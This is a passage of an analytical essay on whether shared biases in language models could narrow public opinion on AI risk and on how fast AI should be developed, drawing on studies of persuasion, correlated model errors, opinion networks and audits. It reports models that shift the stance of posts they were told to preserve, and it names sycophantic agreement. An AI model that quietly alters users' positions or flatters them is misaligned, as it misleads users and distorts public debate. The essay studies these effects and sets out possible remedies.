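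Some evidence supports the assumption that models mostly lean the same way. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans discussed policy proposals with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, or chatted about travel instead. The proposals covered 12 topics, half of them about how AI chatbots should behave and none about the pace of AI. Nobody told the models to persuade. After correction for the number of tests, the choice of model made no significant difference on any topic.

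A shared influence isn't necessarily bad. Hewitt and colleagues chose their proposals from past deliberative polls, in which randomly selected citizens read balanced material, question experts and discuss the issues. People who talked to a model tended to change their views in the same direction as those citizens had. The models may simply have told people things they didn't know. The formula also counts shifts that come from learning, so a large result wouldn't by itself be alarming.

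### Opinions that pass from person to person

The formula leaves out the influence people have on one another. For *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models from five families to draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics, including nuclear energy and cloning, while preserving the writer's meaning. The models still shifted the posts' stance, mostly in similar directions across families, for example towards gun control and against atheism.

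Tsirtsis and colleagues then modelled how such a tilt spreads. In each round, a person's new opinion is a weighted average of the opinion they started with, which has weight λ, and the opinions in the posts they see, which have weight 1 − λ. The AI edits every post, keeping a share *m* of the writer's opinion and replacing the rest with a fixed opinion of its own. If everyone is equally stubborn and friends influence one another equally, the long-run shift in average opinion is the shift from a single edit multiplied by

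(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − *m*))

The factor is about 1.9 when λ is 0.3 and *m* is 0.9, and 4.7 when λ drops to 0.1. Once people give at least half the weight to their original opinion, the factor is always below 1 and the network dampens the tilt. Simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users had 60 percent of them let one Gemma model edit their posts about abortion. The shift reached 8.9 times the one-off bias. But the one-off bias can be very small, and the simulated users never discount a post for sounding machine-written.

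### Asking ten models

People can usually protect themselves against one adviser's mistakes by asking several. This works only if the advisers make different mistakes. If *n* opinions each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*]

Averaging more advisers' estimates reduces their independent error but not the error they share. With ten independent advisers, the variance of the average falls to 10 percent of a single adviser's. With a correlation of 0.9 between advisers, it falls only to 91 percent, and even a thousand advisers couldn't bring it below 90. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) describes a set of dependent sources as equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. If every pair of *n* sources has the same correlation ρ, that number is *n* / (1 +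 (*n* − 1)ρ), so ten advisers with a correlation of 0.9 are equivalent to about 1.1 independent advisers.

Language models make similar mistakes. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models assessed the same software packages. Their answers correlated at about 0.52, so the five assessments together were worth 1.6 independent ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 percent of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 percent. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more among models from the same developer and also among accurate models, so using better models may not help.

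Those questions had right answers, so researchers could count the errors. Nobody can do that for extinction risk, but the same mathematics shows how little the models' agreement proves. When errors have standard deviation σ and correlation ρ, the expected variance among the answers is σ²(1 − ρ). The estimates in Kauk's survey had a standard deviation of 4.6 points, against 23.0 for AI researchers. Suppose one model's estimate is no more reliable than one researcher's, and use the researchers' 23.0 points as σ. Then 1 − ρ is (4.6 / 23.0)², or 0.04, so the correlation is 0.96 and all 241 models together are worth about one independent opinion. The answers would cluster just as tightly if the models were extremely accurate, so we can't tell from the clustering whether the models are accurate or share the same errors.

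Someone who asks ten models sees only that their answers are similar. Kauk warns that AI systems may convey a consensus on AI risk that doesn't exist among humans. This could shift opinion about how fast AI should be developed in either direction, because a 10 percent estimate would alarm someone who thought the risk negligible and reassure someone who feared it was 50 percent. The more predictable harm is that people stop hearing about the disagreement. An official who gets the same figure from every assistant has little reason to ask what to do if the real risk is 1 percent or 50 percent.

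### Whether people come to write and think alike

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) argue in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* that this narrowing goes well beyond risk estimates. Their review, an opinion paper, describes an "illusion of consensus" in which models present the outlook of Western, liberal, highly educated men with high incomes as normal. It also cites experiments in which people who brainstormed with ChatGPT produced more ideas, in more detail, but the ideas were more alike. Sourati and colleagues think this loss of variety hurts groups, because people who reason in different ways can together outperform a group of the most able individuals. They concede that diversity has drawbacks too, since people who share a language and a way of framing problems coordinate more easily.

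The strongest evidence is about style. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2026), in *The shrinking landscape of linguistic diversity in the age of large language models*, analysed more than 880,000 texts and had three models, all now old, rewrite thousands of them. Rewriting reduced the variation in writing complexity by 21 to 50 percent, and in 87 percent of cases the meaning hardly changed (a similarity score above 0.95). For the dispute over speed, uniform prose matters less than whether each writer's position survives the rewriting. A general similarity score would probably miss a change from "AI may need to slow down" to "AI must slow down", and Tsirtsis and colleagues found shifts in the strength of a stance even when they told models to keep the meaning.

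Opinions themselves haven't clearly converged. Hewitt and colleagues found that the spread of views widened by about 0.1 points on a ten-point scale after people talked to a model, a change not significantly different from the control group's. In the deliberative polls, by contrast, the spread shrank. A ten-minute conversation can't show what years of use would do, but the Hewitt result is evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that each conversation pulls everyone towards the same view.

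### Model text as training data

Homogenisation could also reinforce itself. Sourati and colleagues describe a loop in which people absorb a model's phrases and framings and publish them, and developers then train the next model on that text. Kuenzler and Schmid (2025), in *Communication Bias in Large Language Models*, expect biases to grow as developers use more AI-generated text, especially if a few companies dominate the market. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani's 2025 preprint of the review cites evidence that stylistic variety is already falling on Reddit and in scientific writing.

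AI models' views are becoming part of the debate about AI. The Korean newspaper printed three models' recommendations on a slowdown as news, and any model trained on that article will learn from them. Kauk's title states that language models put the risk at 10 percent, so a future model that gives that figure may be repeating what the paper reported about earlier models.

A rough calculation shows when the loop matters. Suppose that human writing on AI policy has no lean, that post-training adds a lean of *b*, and that a share *s* of the next model's training text on the subject comes from the current model. The training text then has *s* times the current model's lean, and post-training adds *b* again. Over many generations the lean settles at

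*b* / (1 − *s*)

If models write 20 percent of the text, the final lean is a quarter larger than *b*. At 50 percent it is twice *b*, and at 90 percent it is ten times *b*. So the loop adds little until models write a large part of what people publish about AI policy. Developers could weaken the loop by filtering out model-written text or relying on older documents. It would be stronger than in the formula if human writers also picked up the lean.

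### What works against a common lean

Most people still hear about AI mainly from sources other than chatbots. Only 1 percent of the Reuters Institute's respondents named AI as their main source of news. These other sources aren't fully separate from chatbots, though, because a third of people who use chatbots for news ask them whether a source is reliable.

Distrust of chatbots protects fewer people than it seems to, because the most distrustful people are largely those who don't use them. Among all respondents, 20 percent trusted news from chatbots, but 44 percent of chatbot users did, compared with 17 percent of everyone else. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites evidence that people resist opposing views less when a chatbot presents them, because they consider it less biased than a human source and less intent on persuading them.

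Users can also choose a model that suits them, and models can adapt to their users. Both reduce the net lean, but the influence can still do harm. Suppose half the public uses a model that moves them 4 points towards restraint, and the other half uses one that moves them 4 points towards speed. The average doesn't change, but the two halves end up 8 points further apart. A single sycophantic model could produce the same result by agreeing with everybody. When people in a country sort themselves among several models, the risk is wider division rather than the common error that a single dominant model could cause.

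Events and party politics have probably moved opinion more than models have. Gottfried and colleagues found that the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the US government's ability to regulate AI effectively rose by 20 points between 2024 and 2026, to 74 percent. Among Republicans it fell from 70 to 61 percent. The change of president presumably explains much of this. Both shifts are larger than the 6-point change that the high case produces in an evenly split vote, even though that case assumed a strong shared lean. A serious accident involving AI could easily have a larger effect, although many people would then ask a chatbot to explain it.

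### Remedies and their costs

The formula shows why consulting several models helps so little. Ten equally reliable models with a correlation of 0.9 reduce the variance by 9 percent, while one model and one equally reliable source with a correlation of 0.2 reduce it by 40 percent. A reader who wants a second opinion on a pause is therefore better served by a person or institution that reasons from different material, though finding one takes longer than asking another model. Asking several models is still useful for finding disagreement, because a lone dissenting answer may be right. On the Colombian law questions, at least one of the 15 models was right 98.4 percent of the time, even though the majority often wasn't.

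A model could also report the spread of expert opinion instead of a single number. "In a 2023 survey, the middle 90 percent of AI researchers gave answers from 0 to 70 percent" is less satisfying than "about 10 percent", but it doesn't suggest a consensus. However, surveys go out of date, and it's hard to choose which experts to cite. Kauk notes that superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and specialists in the relevant fields differ on the risk by roughly a factor of ten, so citing only one group favors one side to some extent.

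Disclosure would tell users which way a model leans. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested something similar with 2,144 Americans who held a common misconception about economics, which ChatGPT tried to correct. ChatGPT changed people's views 28 percent less when they had first read that it was biased against their political party than when they had seen no warning. Of those who read the warning, 22 percent completely reversed their view, compared with 34 percent of those who saw none. A vaguer message, that models have biases which developers try to correct, had a significantly smaller effect.

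A specific warning can reduce a model's influence when the model argues openly, although warnings had no effect on people who used biased writing assistants. But the warning also led people to discount true statements. ChatGPT was defending the consensus among economists, so the warning helped people keep their mistaken views. A label such as "this model leans towards restraint" might likewise lead a reader to dismiss an accurate account of a safety incident. The label would also need to be based on a reliable measurement, and a model's lean can change with the wording of the question.

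Outside audits could supply that measurement. Tsirtsis and colleagues audited a feature on the social network X that uses Grok to explain posts. They gave it 39 posts in favour of abortion rights and 39 against, and sorted 1,170 of its explanatory statements by stance. The statements supported the post's position 35 percent of the time when the post favoured abortion rights and more than half the time when it opposed them. The researchers then removed X's instructions to Grok one at a time and traced the imbalance to a single guideline, which asked for answers "challenging mainstream narratives" and affected the explanations given to every user of the feature. Without that guideline, the bias was no longer statistically significant.

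The researchers could do this because X had published its instructions. European law may not require other companies to disclose as much. Tsirtsis and colleagues conclude that the EU's AI Act requires developers to document their tests but leaves it unclear whether they must test for this kind of nudging. They also doubt that the Digital Services Act, which requires independent audits of very large platforms, covers subtle bias. Kuenzler and Schmid would add competition policy, so that no single company's model informs most of the public. That would reduce one company's power over opinion, but it wouldn't necessarily lead to a wider range of views, since the models in Kauk's survey came from 33 developers and still agreed.

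Audits also have drawbacks. Auditors must choose what to test, and asking a model directly for its opinion can mislead them. The models that Tsirtsis and colleagues tested gave favourable answers about atheism when asked, yet slanted posts against it when editing them. Auditors also often use one language model to grade another, which can add the grader's bias to the results. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HUMANAGENCYBENCH*, partly addressed this by comparing four models' grades with those of 468 people. A single overall score isn't enough either, because in their test of 20 models, Anthropic's did best at supporting users' control over their own decisions but worst at respecting users' unusual values.

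### The case against strict neutrality

Developers could respond to a shared lean by training models not to take sides, but the models would still influence people. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 83 people discussed an issue with a chatbot that always disagreed with them, always agreed or gave balanced replies. Of these people, 59 percent changed their opinion with the chatbot that disagreed, 33 percent with the one that agreed and 31 percent with the balanced one. The study had no group without a chatbot, so some of them might have changed their opinion anyway.

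Strict neutrality could also keep people from hearing a well-founded warning. If tests showed a substantial chance of the next generation of AI escaping human control, a model that gave equal space to the view that nothing was wrong would mislead millions of users in the same way. Sturgeon and colleagues count correcting misinformation as support for a user's agency, even when it means contradicting the user, because people can't pursue their goals with false beliefs. By the same reasoning, a model that doesn't warn people about a serious danger leaves them less able to decide for themselves.

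It is hard to tell which warnings are well founded, and agreement among models can't settle the question if 241 of them may amount to one independent opinion. Supporters of speed can also object to neutral models, since Andreessen would say that they withhold a warning about the patients who will die if AI is delayed. A model that many people consult also spreads a mistaken warning as widely as a correct one.

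I think the best approach is for models to separate evidence from recommendations. A model could volunteer relevant evidence, such as a failed safety test or an incident like the attack by a swarm of AI agents in 2026, and say how strong that evidence is. It would leave the user to choose between a 14-day wait, a long pause and no delay. This would be less useful to people who want a direct answer. A model could also still favor one side through its choice of facts, for example by mentioning every AI accident but no cure that AI had helped to find, so auditors would have to check what it leaves out as well as what it advises.
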